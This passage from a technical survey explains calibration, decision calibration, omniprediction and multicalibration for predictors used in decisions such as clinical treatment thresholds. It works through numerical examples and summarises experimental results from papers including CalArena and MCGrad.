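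The result matters to a buyer because applying a threshold to a non-decreasing function of a score is the same as choosing a cutoff on the original score. A clinic that applies a threshold based on its own losses to the isotonic predictions therefore does about as well as if it had searched the provider's data for the cutoff that minimized those losses. To come within ε of the best adjustment on new cases, with probability 1 − δ, the provider needs a number of cases proportional to log(1/(εδ))/ε². Halving ε requires slightly more than four times as many cases.

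The guarantee covers only adjustments that keep the model's ranking. If patients scored at 10% are ill more often than patients scored at 20%, isotonic regression gives both groups the same risk, although a buyer might do better by treating only the first group. Gopalan and colleagues show that a cruder method can handle some of these situations. The provider sorts the predictions into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each prediction with the frequency of the outcome in its bin. This does nearly as well as any rule that acts on up to r separate ranges of the score, but the number of bins has to grow with r².

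The guarantee for new cases also requires a bounded loss, and log loss is unbounded. In the example of six patients, the lowest new prediction is exactly 0. If a later patient with that prediction is ill, the log loss is infinite. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports that isotonic regression did very badly on log loss for this reason. A hospital with a threshold of 7.7% has a bounded loss, but it should still distrust a predicted risk of exactly 0 that comes from a small pool.

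The largest comparison so far, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), suggests that smooth functions are usually a better choice than binning. It tested dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, judging each by how much it improved proper losses. General-purpose machine-learning models did poorly as calibrators. The amount of calibration data also matters. Across 104 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* found that a curve with a squared term was no better than simpler ones when there were few calibration cases, but did better when there were more.

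### Many possible outcomes

A skin-disease model returns a list of probabilities, one for each condition. *Full calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues call distribution calibration, requires that among the cases given a list q, the conditions occur in the proportions stated in q. The same argument applies as for yes-or-no outcomes, so both promises would hold for every buyer of a fully calibrated model.

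No provider has enough data to achieve full calibration with many outcomes, unless the model's predictions take only a few distinct values. With seven conditions and each probability rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists of probabilities. With 20 conditions there are about 20 million. Most of these lists turn up at most once in the data. If only one patient has a given list, and that patient has melanoma, nobody can tell whether the list's 20% for melanoma was right. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that even distinguishing a fully calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of cases exponential in the number of outcomes.

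Providers therefore usually aim for something weaker. Zhao and colleagues worked out exactly which decisions each kind of calibration covers.

| Kind of calibration | What it requires | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class | When the highest probability is 80%, that outcome occurs 80% of the time | Naming the outcome, or declining to name one at a fixed cost |
| Classwise | Each outcome's probability is calibrated when considered on its own | Saying whether one particular outcome is present, or declining to say |
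| Decision calibration for K actions | Predicted and actual average loss agree for every loss with K actions | Any choice among K actions |
| Full | The whole list of probabilities is calibrated | Any decision |

Top-class calibration is of little use to a clinic choosing between treatments. If a lesion has a 60% chance of being benign and a 40% chance of being malignant, the 40% usually matters more to the clinic.

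Classwise calibration, though it sounds stronger, can fail when a decision depends on two outcomes together. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum give the example of a model that is calibrated for cats and for dogs but not for "cat or dog". The same could happen at a skin clinic that treats a lesion if it is either melanoma or carcinoma. The table shows four equal-sized groups of patients.

| Group | Predicted melanoma, carcinoma | Actual melanoma, carcinoma | Predicted either | Actual either |
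|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 10%, 40% | 0%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 40%, 10% | 50%, 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 40%, 40% | 30%, 30% | 80% | 60% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for melanoma. It predicts a 10% risk of melanoma for groups 1 and 2, and on average 10% of those patients have it. It predicts a 40% risk for groups 3 and 4, and 40% of them have it. The model is also perfectly calibrated for carcinoma. But a clinic with a treatment threshold of 30% would send group 1 home, although 40% of those patients have cancer.

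### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration as a compromise between these weak notions and full calibration. The provider declares a set of losses L. The predictor is decision calibrated for L if, for every loss ℓ in L and every rule δ that is the best response to some loss in L with the same actions:

E[ℓ(δ(p), ỹ)] = E[ℓ(δ(p), y)]

As before, y is the actual outcome and ỹ is a hypothetical one drawn from the predicted probabilities. The definition requires the loss estimate to be correct even when the decision-maker follows a rule suited to someone else's loss function.

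Both promises follow quickly. Accurate loss estimation is the equation itself, with δ set to the decision-maker's own best response a(p). No regret takes three steps:

E[ℓ(a(p), y)] = E[ℓ(a(p), ỹ)] ≤ E[ℓ(δ(p), ỹ)] = E[ℓ(δ(p), y)]

The two equalities follow from the definition, applied first to a and then to δ. The inequality between them holds because a(p) is defined as the best action when the outcomes follow the predictions. The decision-maker therefore can't reduce its loss by acting as if it had a different loss function in L.

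If L contains every possible loss, decision calibration is the same as full calibration and just as hard to achieve. Zhao and colleagues restrict L to losses with K actions, because few decision-makers choose among thousands of options. For any single loss in this set, a buyer loses nothing by accepting decision calibration instead of full calibration. The buyer can replace all the predictions that lead to the same action with their average. The result has at most K distinct predictions, is fully calibrated, and leads to the same actions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) adds that, under decision calibration, plain best response is also the right policy for a decision-maker guarding against the worst case.

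### Finding and correcting the errors

There are infinitely many losses with K actions, so the provider cannot check them one at a time. Zhao and colleagues instead search over ways of dividing up the predictions. An action's expected loss is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities, so a flat boundary separates the predictions that lead to one action from those that lead to another. A buyer with K actions therefore divides the space of predictions into K regions with flat boundaries.

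Let y now be a list with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest, and let ℓ_a be the list of losses for action a under each outcome. The error in the buyer's loss estimate is the sum, over the actions, of

ℓ_a · E[(p − y) × 1{p is in region a}]

where the last factor is 1 for predictions in the region and 0 for all others. If predictions and outcomes agree on average within each region, the estimate is right for any table of losses. If they do not, some table of losses will expose the error. For losses of a fixed size, the largest error that any table can produce is

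Σ_a ‖E[(p − y) × 1{p is in region a}]‖

The provider thus has to find the partition that maximizes this sum. If the maximum is no more than ε, the model is decision calibrated to within ε. Estimating the sum takes a polynomial number of cases. The bound that Zhao and colleagues prove grows with the square of the number of outcomes and the cube of the number of actions.

If the sum is too large, the provider can correct the predictions with a loop:

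1. Find the partition with the largest total error on the calibration data.
2. In each region, calculate the average difference between the outcomes and the predictions.
3. Add that difference to every prediction in the region, and adjust any result that is no longer a valid set of probabilities.
4. Repeat until no partition has a total error above ε.

With two actions, the loop corrects the four groups at the skin clinic in two passes. The table shows the predictions for melanoma and carcinoma.

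| Group | Original | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 10% | 10%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| 2 | 10%, 40% | 10%, 50% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% |
| 3 | 40%, 10% | 40%, 0% | 50%, 0% | 50%, 0% |
| 4 | 40%, 40% | 40%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

One of the two worst partitions at the start separates groups with low melanoma predictions from groups with high ones. The melanoma predictions are right on average on both sides, but carcinoma is 10 points more common than predicted on the low side and 10 points less common on the high side. Pass 1 corrects this. The worst partition is then the one between low and high carcinoma predictions, where the melanoma predictions are 10 points too high on one side and 10 points too low on the other. Pass 2 corrects that. Real data will not work out so neatly. The loop stops once the averages over regions are right, even if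 the predictions for smaller groups are still wrong.

The loop has to stop because each pass reduces the mean squared error on the calibration data by at least ε²/K, and that error cannot fall below zero. The number of passes is therefore at most proportional to K/ε², which is on the order of 300 for three actions and a tolerance of 0.1. For the same reason, the corrections do not increase the mean squared error, apart from a small sampling error.

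The hard part is finding the worst partition. Moving a boundary slightly usually changes nothing, because no prediction crosses it, so the gradient is zero. Zhao and colleagues soften the boundaries with a softmax function, which divides each prediction among the regions in proportions that change smoothly as the boundaries move. This makes it possible to search by gradient descent. The softened condition is slightly stricter than the original, so a predictor that satisfies it is decision calibrated.

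However, gradient descent may miss the worst partition. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that the search is as hard as finding the flat boundary that best separates two kinds of points when no flat boundary separates them perfectly. Computer scientists do not expect to solve that problem efficiently when there are many dimensions. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum add that Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the amount of data needed, but not on the computing time. So a provider whose search finds no violation cannot be sure that none exists.

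Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose *projected smooth calibration* as an alternative that a provider can check efficiently. For every subset of the outcomes, such as "melanoma or carcinoma", it ensures that the sum of the predicted probabilities is close to a calibrated prediction for that subset. To do this, it replaces hard thresholds with weighting functions that change gradually. For any fixed tolerance α, the computing time is polynomial in the number of outcomes, but the exponent grows in proportion to 1/α, so high precision still requires a lot of computing time.

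### The 2021 experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested their loop on the skin-lesion images of HAM10000, where the hospital's true loss had been much greater than its predicted loss. They used about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing. Temperature scaling improved every method, so they applied it first. After the loop ran, the hospital's predicted loss almost matched its true loss.

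They also drew 500 random loss functions with three actions. About five passes were enough to shrink both the average and the worst gap between predicted and actual loss. The gaps shrank more than with Dirichlet calibration, a standard method that adjusts all the outcomes' log probabilities together. The average decision loss fell only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points and squared error fell by 0.010. When the loss functions had five actions instead of three, overfitting began sooner.

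The second test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and models that others had already trained. The researchers used 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing, and varied the number of categories from 10 to 1,000. With all 1,000 categories, the loop still reduced the gap, but it helped less, needed more passes and overfitted more. Dirichlet calibration worked reasonably well with 10 categories and very badly with 1,000. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average.

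In these experiments, decision calibration improved loss estimates much more than it improved decisions. A clinic that adopts a decision-calibrated model should expect better forecasts of its losses, but perhaps only slightly lower losses. Random loss functions are also a rough stand-in for real ones, because in a real clinic one or two errors are usually much worse than the rest.

### Other kinds of loss

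A list of probabilities is enough to compute any expected loss when the outcome is one of several categories. But if the outcome is a quantity, a forecast of its average may not be enough, as with the shop that had to order stock before knowing the demand. The shop's loss is *nonlinear*, because an extra unit of demand adds to the loss only once the stock has run out. Risk-averse decision-makers, who give extra weight to extreme results, often have nonlinear losses.

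The standard remedy is to predict other features of the outcome as well, such as the chance that demand exceeds 100 units, until the expected loss is a weighted sum of the predictions. The number of features, m, can be enormous. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, prove that checking decision calibration then takes at least on the order of √m cases if decision-makers always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss. They avoid this by assuming a *smooth* best response, in which the probability of choosing action a is proportional to

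exp(−β × predicted loss of a)

With β = 10 and predicted losses of 0.4 and 0.5, the decision-maker would choose the better action 73% of the time. Under this assumption, the number of cases needed no longer depends on m. It grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ for a version of the 2021 loop adapted to finite data, so halving the error takes 16 times as many cases instead of 64. But a hospital with a fixed cutoff does not choose probabilistically. Raising β brings the smooth response closer to a cutoff, though the guarantee still applies only to the smooth response.

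*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers risk-averse decision-makers who want a good result with, say, 95% probability and will accept a worse average in exchange. Decision calibration makes predicted and actual losses agree on average, so it does not by itself give them that assurance.

In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) give up part of the guarantee to make it easier to check. They start with one decision-maker's utility, which is loss with the sign reversed. For each case, they compute the utility the decision-maker would expect from the prediction. For every interval of expected utility, such as 0.2 to 0.3, they then compare the average expected utility of the cases in it with the average utility obtained. The *utility calibration error* is the largest of these differences after each is weighted by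 the share of cases in its interval. This involves only one number per case, however many outcomes there are.

If the utility calibration error is small, the decision-maker can trust its estimate of how well it will do, including in cases where it expects to do badly. Its decisions may still not be the best available, but Hegazy and colleagues prove a limited form of no regret. If the decision-maker acts whenever its expected utility passes a threshold, adjusting that expected utility with a non-decreasing function can reduce its average loss by at most twice the utility calibration error.

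In a paper presented at AISTATS, Hegazy and colleagues (2026) also tested several recalibration methods on ImageNet, including their own, which repeatedly finds the largest utility error and adjusts the predictions there.

| Method | Squared error | Classwise error | Top-class error | Utility calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.000246 | 0.094 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.218 | 0.000126 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
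| Isotonic regression | 0.229 | 0.000110 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.000134 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.000156 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

Isotonic regression had the lowest classwise error but the highest squared error, even higher than with no recalibration. A buyer that receives only the classwise figure could therefore choose the wrong method for its decision. Isotonic regression's guarantee is for yes-or-no outcomes. With many categories, a provider has to fit each one separately and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

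A model's overall utility estimate can also look accurate because its errors cancel. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) considers outcomes arranged in a tree, such as whether a lesion is benign or malignant and then the type of malignancy. A model might overestimate utility by 0.1 at the first branch and underestimate it by 0.1 at the second, leaving no error in the total. A clinic that only needed to know whether a lesion was malignant would still be misled. Futami and colleagues measure the error at each branch separately and correct only the branches where it is too large.

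### What the guarantee leaves out

A decision-maker should first check that its loss is in the set the model was calibrated for. A model that is decision calibrated for three actions may not work for a clinic that chooses among five. The error that the tolerance ε allows also grows with the largest loss. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 patients, Hospital A, whose largest loss is 9 for a missed case, could have a loss estimate that is off by 0.01 × 9 × 1,000 = 90. Its regret could be twice that, because the proof of no regret uses the approximate equality twice. Hospital B's largest loss is 1, so its loss estimate could be off by only 10.

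The loss, like the decision rule, cannot depend on anything about the patient except the prediction. If a biopsy is riskier for patients who take blood thinners, the clinic has two loss functions, one for each group of patients. The model may be calibrated for the combined population but not for either group. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within many groups at once.

The guarantee holds for the population that supplied the recalibration data. If the hospitals' model is wrong because their patients differ from the provider's, a provider that recalibrates on its own patients will find no error and leave the 5% unchanged. It needs outcomes from the hospitals, or some other way to correct for the difference.

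With the right data, recalibration raises the low group's predicted risk to 15%. Both groups are then above Hospital A's threshold of 10%, so the hospital treats everyone. It correctly expects a loss of 790, the same as if it treated everyone without a model. Calibration has made the model trustworthy for Hospital A but not useful, because the predictions never change what the hospital does.

A model would be useful to Hospital A only if it identified some patients whose risk is below 10%. No recalibration method can do this, because all 600 patients in the low group have the same original prediction and so must get the same new one. To distinguish between them, the provider would have to use the other information it has about each patient.

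## Building one predictor that serves many loss functions

A calibrated model may not use all the useful information about patients. In the two-hospital example, suppose 300 of the 600 low-scoring patients are under 50 and never have the disease, while all the other patients are older and have a 30% risk. A doctor at Hospital A who ignored the model and treated only the older patients would lose 490, all from needless treatments, compared with 790 for following the recalibrated model. The no-regret guarantee does not cover the doctor's rule, because that rule uses age.

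*Omniprediction* adds a comparison with rules that use the patient's other information. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Omnipredictors* for providers that do not know how buyers will use their predictions. For example, the same prediction that someone has an infectious disease might help decide both whether they can go for a walk and whether they can work in a nursing home.

### What an omnipredictor promises

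The provider has to declare three things:

- The *loss class* L is the set of loss functions that the promise covers.
- The *comparison class* C is the set of rules that the predictor has to match. Each rule c takes the information x about a case and returns an action. C might contain every cutoff on age, or every small decision tree.
- The *error* ε is how far the predictor may fall short.

Let a_ℓ(p) be the best response to a prediction p under the loss ℓ. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for L and C if, for every ℓ in L:

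E[ℓ(a_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε

The best rule on the right can differ for each loss, and one set of predictions has to match all of these rules. The buyer only has to work out its best response, which takes no data or retraining. The table shows how four buyers would use the same prediction of 30%.

| Buyer's loss | Best response to 30% |
|---|---|
| Hospital A: 9 for a missed case, 1 for a needless treatment | Treat |
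| Hospital B: 1 for either error | Do not treat |
| Squared difference between a reported number and the outcome | Report 0.3 |
| Absolute difference between a reported number and the outcome | Report 0 |

A provider cannot always get the same result by training for one loss and then recalibrating. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of two measurements, x₁ and x₂, where the true risk is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). For a buyer with a threshold of 50%, the best straight boundary is x₁ = x₂, so the score x₁ − x₂ works perfectly. But a patient with measurements of 0.5 and 1.0 has a risk of 33% and a score of −0.5, while a patient with 0.1 and 0.4 has a risk of 20% and a score of −0.3. The score ranks these patients in the wrong order, and Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot reverse it, so a buyer with a threshold of 25% will get at least one of them wrong. An omnipredictor has to be more complicated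 than any single linear score to match the best linear score for every threshold.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The usual way to build an omnipredictor is to make the predictions right on average in many overlapping groups. Let G be a collection of functions of x, such as a function that is 1 for women and 0 for men. A predictor is *multiaccurate* for G if, for every g in G:

E[g(x) × (y − p(x))] = 0

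For a function that marks a group, this means that the average prediction in the group equals the frequency of the outcome there. *Multicalibration* requires the same thing separately at each value of the prediction:

E[g(x) × (y − p(x)) | p(x)] = 0

In practice, both hold only up to some tolerance. A predictor that is multiaccurate for G and calibrated overall has *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which is weaker than multicalibration. The table shows a model that has calibrated multiaccuracy for men and women but is not multicalibrated. Each combination of sex and prediction has 250 patients.

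| | Ill among those predicted 20% | Ill among those predicted 40% | Average prediction | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Men | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

A clinic that saw only men and used a 25% threshold would leave half of them untreated, although 30% of them are ill. Multicalibration would rule this out.

### Why calibration and multiaccuracy are enough

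Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, give a short argument that calibrated multiaccuracy implies omniprediction. As before, let ỹ be an imaginary outcome drawn with the predicted probability. For any loss ℓ in L and any rule c in C:

E[ℓ(a_ℓ(p), y)] ≈ E[ℓ(a_ℓ(p), ỹ)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), ỹ)] ≈ E[ℓ(c(x), y)]

The first step replaces the real outcomes with outcomes drawn from the predicted probabilities, and calibration ensures that this barely changes the buyer's loss. The predictions are the true probabilities for these simulated outcomes, so no rule can beat the best response, even if it uses everything in x. The last step restores the real outcomes for the rule c. If each replacement changes the loss by at most ε, the predictor's loss is at most 2ε higher than the rule's.

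Multiaccuracy is needed for the last step. With a yes-or-no outcome, write Δℓ(t) = ℓ(t, 1) − ℓ(t, 0) for how much the outcome changes the loss from action t. Then:

E[ℓ(c(x), y)] − E[ℓ(c(x), ỹ)] = E[Δℓ(c(x)) × (y − p(x))]

The right side is zero if the predictor is multiaccurate for the function Δℓ(c(x)). If c only assigns patients to treatment or no treatment, this function takes one value for the patients assigned treatment and another for the rest. The predictions therefore need to be right on average in each group.

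At Hospital A this step fails for the calibrated model and the rule of treating only older patients. Going by the model's predictions, the rule would miss 45 cases among the younger patients and give 535 needless treatments, for a loss of 45 × 9 + 535 = 940. That looks worse than the 790 from treating everyone, but the rule's real loss is 490, because the model is wrong about both age groups.

Which functions a provider has to check depends on the losses it wants to cover. According to Gopalan and colleagues, if every rule in the comparison class C gives a yes-or-no answer, calibration plus multiaccuracy for C covers every bounded loss. If the rules return numbers, the same conditions cover the losses behind standard regression models, such as squared error and log loss. *Omnipredictors* proves that multicalibration for C covers all convex losses that do not change too sharply with the action.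 But this guarantee does not necessarily cover rules that apply a cutoff to a function in C. A clinic that treats patients whose risk score exceeds 7 should therefore ask the provider to include that cutoff rule in C, not just the score.

The first step of the argument shows that calibrated multiaccuracy lets a buyer accurately estimate its loss from using the predictions, and the last step shows that the buyer can also estimate the loss from its existing rule. Omniprediction alone guarantees neither. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor can get even the overall frequency of the outcome wrong by 25 percentage points. If half the patients are ill, in a pattern that no rule in C can detect, predicting 50% for everyone does about as well as any rule in C. Raising the prediction to 100% for the patients who are ill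 moves those predictions towards the truth, so it cannot make decisions worse, but the average prediction becomes 75%. A buyer that wants to forecast its losses should therefore ask for calibration as well as omniprediction.

### Finding and repairing violations

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018, along with an algorithm that starts from any trained model and repeatedly corrects it:

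1. Divide the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For each group and bin, compare the average prediction with the frequency of the outcome.
3. If they differ by too much, shift the predictions for that group and bin by the difference.
4. Repeat until no large difference remains.

A shift can upset the balance in an overlapping group, so the algorithm may have to adjust the same patients' predictions several times. Like the loop for decision calibration, it eventually stops because each correction lowers the mean squared error. If the provider corrects a violation only when the gap times the share of cases affected exceeds α, there can be at most 1/α² corrections.

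When there are too many groups to list, the provider can fit a small model, such as a shallow decision tree, to the errors y − p(x). If the tree predicts the errors better than chance, its branches identify groups that need correcting. *Omnipredictors* proves that a provider can build an omnipredictor for a broad class of convex losses using only a *weak learner*, a method that finds a rule slightly better than guessing whenever C contains a good one. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the correction algorithm adds another function from C at each step, so the final model is more complex than both the original and the functions it was tested against.

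Calibrated multiaccuracy takes fewer corrections. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm alternates between making the predictions multiaccurate and recalibrating them, and both steps lower the squared error. The table shows the algorithm applied to the hospitals' model, using the two age groups.

| | Patients | Calibrated model | Younger group corrected | Older group corrected | Recalibrated | Actual |
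|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 300 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Older, low score | 300 | 15% | 15% | 21.4% | 30% | 30% |
| Older, high score | 400 | 30% | 30% | 36.4% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean squared error | | 0.1605 | 0.1538 | 0.1509 | 0.1470 | |

After both age groups have been corrected, the model is multiaccurate but not calibrated. A hospital that counted a missed case as twice as bad as a needless treatment would treat patients whose predicted risk was above 33%. It would therefore treat the 400 patients with a predicted risk of 36.4% and have a loss of 460, although treating nobody would give a loss of only 420. Recalibration removes this error. Hospital A then treats only the older patients and has a loss of 490, the same as under the doctor's rule, and it can compute that loss from the predictions.

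### How much data it takes

A provider might want to match every possible rule, not just those in a limited class. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that this is essentially the same as learning the true probabilities. If D is the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, the most any buyer with a bounded loss could gain by switching to the true probabilities is between D²/210 and 2D. Learning those probabilities takes an enormous amount of data when there are many inputs. If the provider knows only that the risk changes gradually with k inputs, D may shrink no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)) as the number of cases n grows.

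Limiting the comparison class makes the task feasible. Let d be the VC dimension of C, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. The table compares how the error falls as n grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Goal | Error with n cases | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, with 10 inputs | n^(−1/12) at best | 4,096 times as much |
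| Calibrated multiaccuracy | √(d/n) + n^(−2/5) at best | About 5.7 times as much when n is large |
| Omniprediction for all bounded proper losses | √(d/n) | 4 times as much |
| Lowest loss for one buyer | √(d/n) | 4 times as much |

The last two rows are the same, so a provider can serve every buyer with about as much data as it needs to serve one. Calibrated multiaccuracy takes more data because its two requirements conflict. To check calibration, the provider needs many cases with the same prediction, so it must use few distinct predictions. But multiaccuracy may require predictions that vary finely with x.

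Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the n^(−2/5) term appears only when the provider measures calibration by the average gap between each prediction and the frequency of the outcome. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) uses a weaker condition called *proper calibration*. It requires predictions to be right on average among all cases with predictions below any given threshold, so errors at neighbouring predictions can cancel. Combined with multiaccuracy, this is enough for the argument about imaginary outcomes, and it avoids the n^(−2/5) term. The data needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε¹⁰ for the alternating algorithm, so halving the error would take 4 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. The result covers all bounded convex losses and all bounded proper losses.

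### Combining the best rule for each threshold

Gibbs and Tibshirani study two methods that aim for omniprediction directly. Both use the fact that, apart from some technical exceptions, every bounded proper loss is a weighted mixture of losses for single thresholds. A predictor that does well at every threshold on a fine grid therefore does well for every buyer. The provider first finds the best rule in C for each threshold, then has to combine these rules into a single set of probabilities.

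One method treats this as a game between two algorithms. The first puts more weight on thresholds where the predictor is doing worse than the rule for that threshold. The second chooses the prediction that does best under the current weights, whatever the outcome. They play one round for each case in the data, and the final predictor is an average over the rounds. This predictor is random, so the same patient could get different predictions on different occasions. It is also slow to use, because each prediction requires solving one small optimisation problem for every round played.

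The other method merges the rules directly. Suppose the rule for a threshold of 10% puts a patient's risk below 10%, but the rule for 50% puts it above 50%. The method calculates how often the outcome occurred among all patients for whom the rules contradict each other in this way, and places the prediction below 10%, between 10% and 50%, or above 50% to match. It merges the rules for neighbouring thresholds in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until one predictor is left. This predictor is deterministic and achieves the same error rate as the game.

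They tested both methods, along with the alternating algorithm for calibrated multiaccuracy, on forecasts from a competition to predict daily sales at ten Walmart stores. They converted the forecasts into probabilities that a store would sell at least one unit of a product that day. The comparison class was 43 of the competition's top 50 forecasters. For each threshold, they chose the forecaster with the lowest loss on 500 product-store pairs from day 7. They combined the chosen forecasters using data from day 14 and tested the resulting predictor on day 21. They measured the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the predictor's loss and that of the forecaster chosen for that threshold.

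The alternating algorithm had the largest error. It did worse even than picking the single best forecaster on day 14, which comes with no guarantee. The game and the direct method did about equally well when the number of thresholds grew with the sample. With 16 thresholds, the game had almost no error after 25 cases, while the direct method needed more data to do as well. These results use the best setting of each method, which a provider would have to find for itself. In a simulated example, the direct method always did best with its one adjustable parameter set to zero, but the game needed careful tuning.

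### Fixed predictions and many groups

An auditor may not be able to reproduce random predictions. Such predictions can also appear calibrated when no fixed version of them would be. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) imagine two equally common types of patient, one never ill and the other always ill. A random predictor gives the first type a risk of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. A third of the patients given a risk of 1/3 are ill, as are two-thirds of those given 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if the provider fixes one of these two predictions for each type, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

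Noarov and Roth build a fixed predictor by limiting how random the predictions can be. Their algorithm gives each kind of case a range of plausible risks, narrow for cases that are common in the data and wide for rare ones. It then trains a random predictor that has to stay close to these ranges, and fixes the random choices in advance. Common cases have little randomness left to fix, and the errors on rare cases mostly average out. The multicalibrated predictor needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/ε⁶ for earlier fixed predictors. For omniprediction the number is proportional to 1/ε². Both match the best possible rates for random predictors. Gibbs and Tibshirani's direct method had already achieved the omniprediction rate for proper losses, but not for the wider range of losses that Okoroafor and colleagues cover.

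Buyers often have different patients as well as different losses. An intensive-care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary might use the same risk estimates for different groups of patients. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends omniprediction to cover such groups. For every loss in L, the predictor has to match the best rule in C within every group in a declared collection, and the groups can overlap. The permitted error in a group that makes up a share s of the population is ε/√s, so it is ten times as large for a group of 1% as for the whole population.

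Panprediction needs little more data than omniprediction. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and rules, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 at most doubles it. Balakrishnan and colleagues' method needed a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² for randomized predictions and 1/ε³ for fixed ones, where ε is the allowed error. Noarov and Roth reduced the requirement for fixed predictions to 1/ε².

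Most of these results are for yes-or-no outcomes. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, give methods for outcomes made up of several quantities, but in general the data required grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

### Whether it helps in practice

A provider may not need a special algorithm if ordinary training already produces a multicalibrated model. Correcting wrong predictions for a group lowers the training loss, so a flexible model trained to minimise that loss may already have made the correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops a theory of this kind, although its proofs assume an idealised training process.

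Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested the idea on five tabular datasets, two of text and two of images. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as older people or Black women. The models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. They compared ordinary training on its own, followed by a standard recalibration method, and followed by a multicalibration algorithm. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. Data used for multicalibration could not also be used for training, as would be true for a real provider. The main measure was the calibration error in the group where it was highest.

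On tabular data, multicalibration did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated in each group. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did almost as well as the multicalibration algorithms, with far less computing and nothing to tune. The multicalibration algorithms helped more with models that were initially poorly calibrated, and with large image and language models. These algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and could easily overfit. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) suggests that rounding the predictions into bins at every step, as these algorithms do, is part of the problem.

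Experience at Meta has been more favourable. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that the company uses on hundreds of models. In each round, the algorithm fits a series of small decision trees to the errors left by the previous round, using the current prediction as an extra input. The trees can therefore find combinations such as "younger users with predictions above 40%" without binning or a predefined list of groups. The algorithm stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls, so it may leave the original model unchanged.

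The researchers first tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, with logistic regression as the original model. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large number of groups. MCGrad reduced this by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. On a short list of named groups, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm, although only that algorithm had been given the list. Logistic regression is a simple model, so some of the improvement may come from adding decision trees rather than from multicalibration.

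The tests on Meta's own models partly avoid this problem, because 27 of the models already used boosted decision trees and Platt scaling. In live experiments, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of those 27. On a second platform, the researchers compared 120 models with and without MCGrad.

| | Models improved | Median change | Change at the worst 10% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
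| Log loss | 88.7% | −1.39% | +0.02% |
| Calibration error | 86.0% | −53.8% | +7.6% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 76.7% | +0.32% | −2.07% |

In a second round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3%, but calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst 10%. The researchers examined a sample of the models that got worse and found that most of the failures came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test sets from different populations. The baseline models on the second platform had no recalibration, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved part of the improvement in calibration error.

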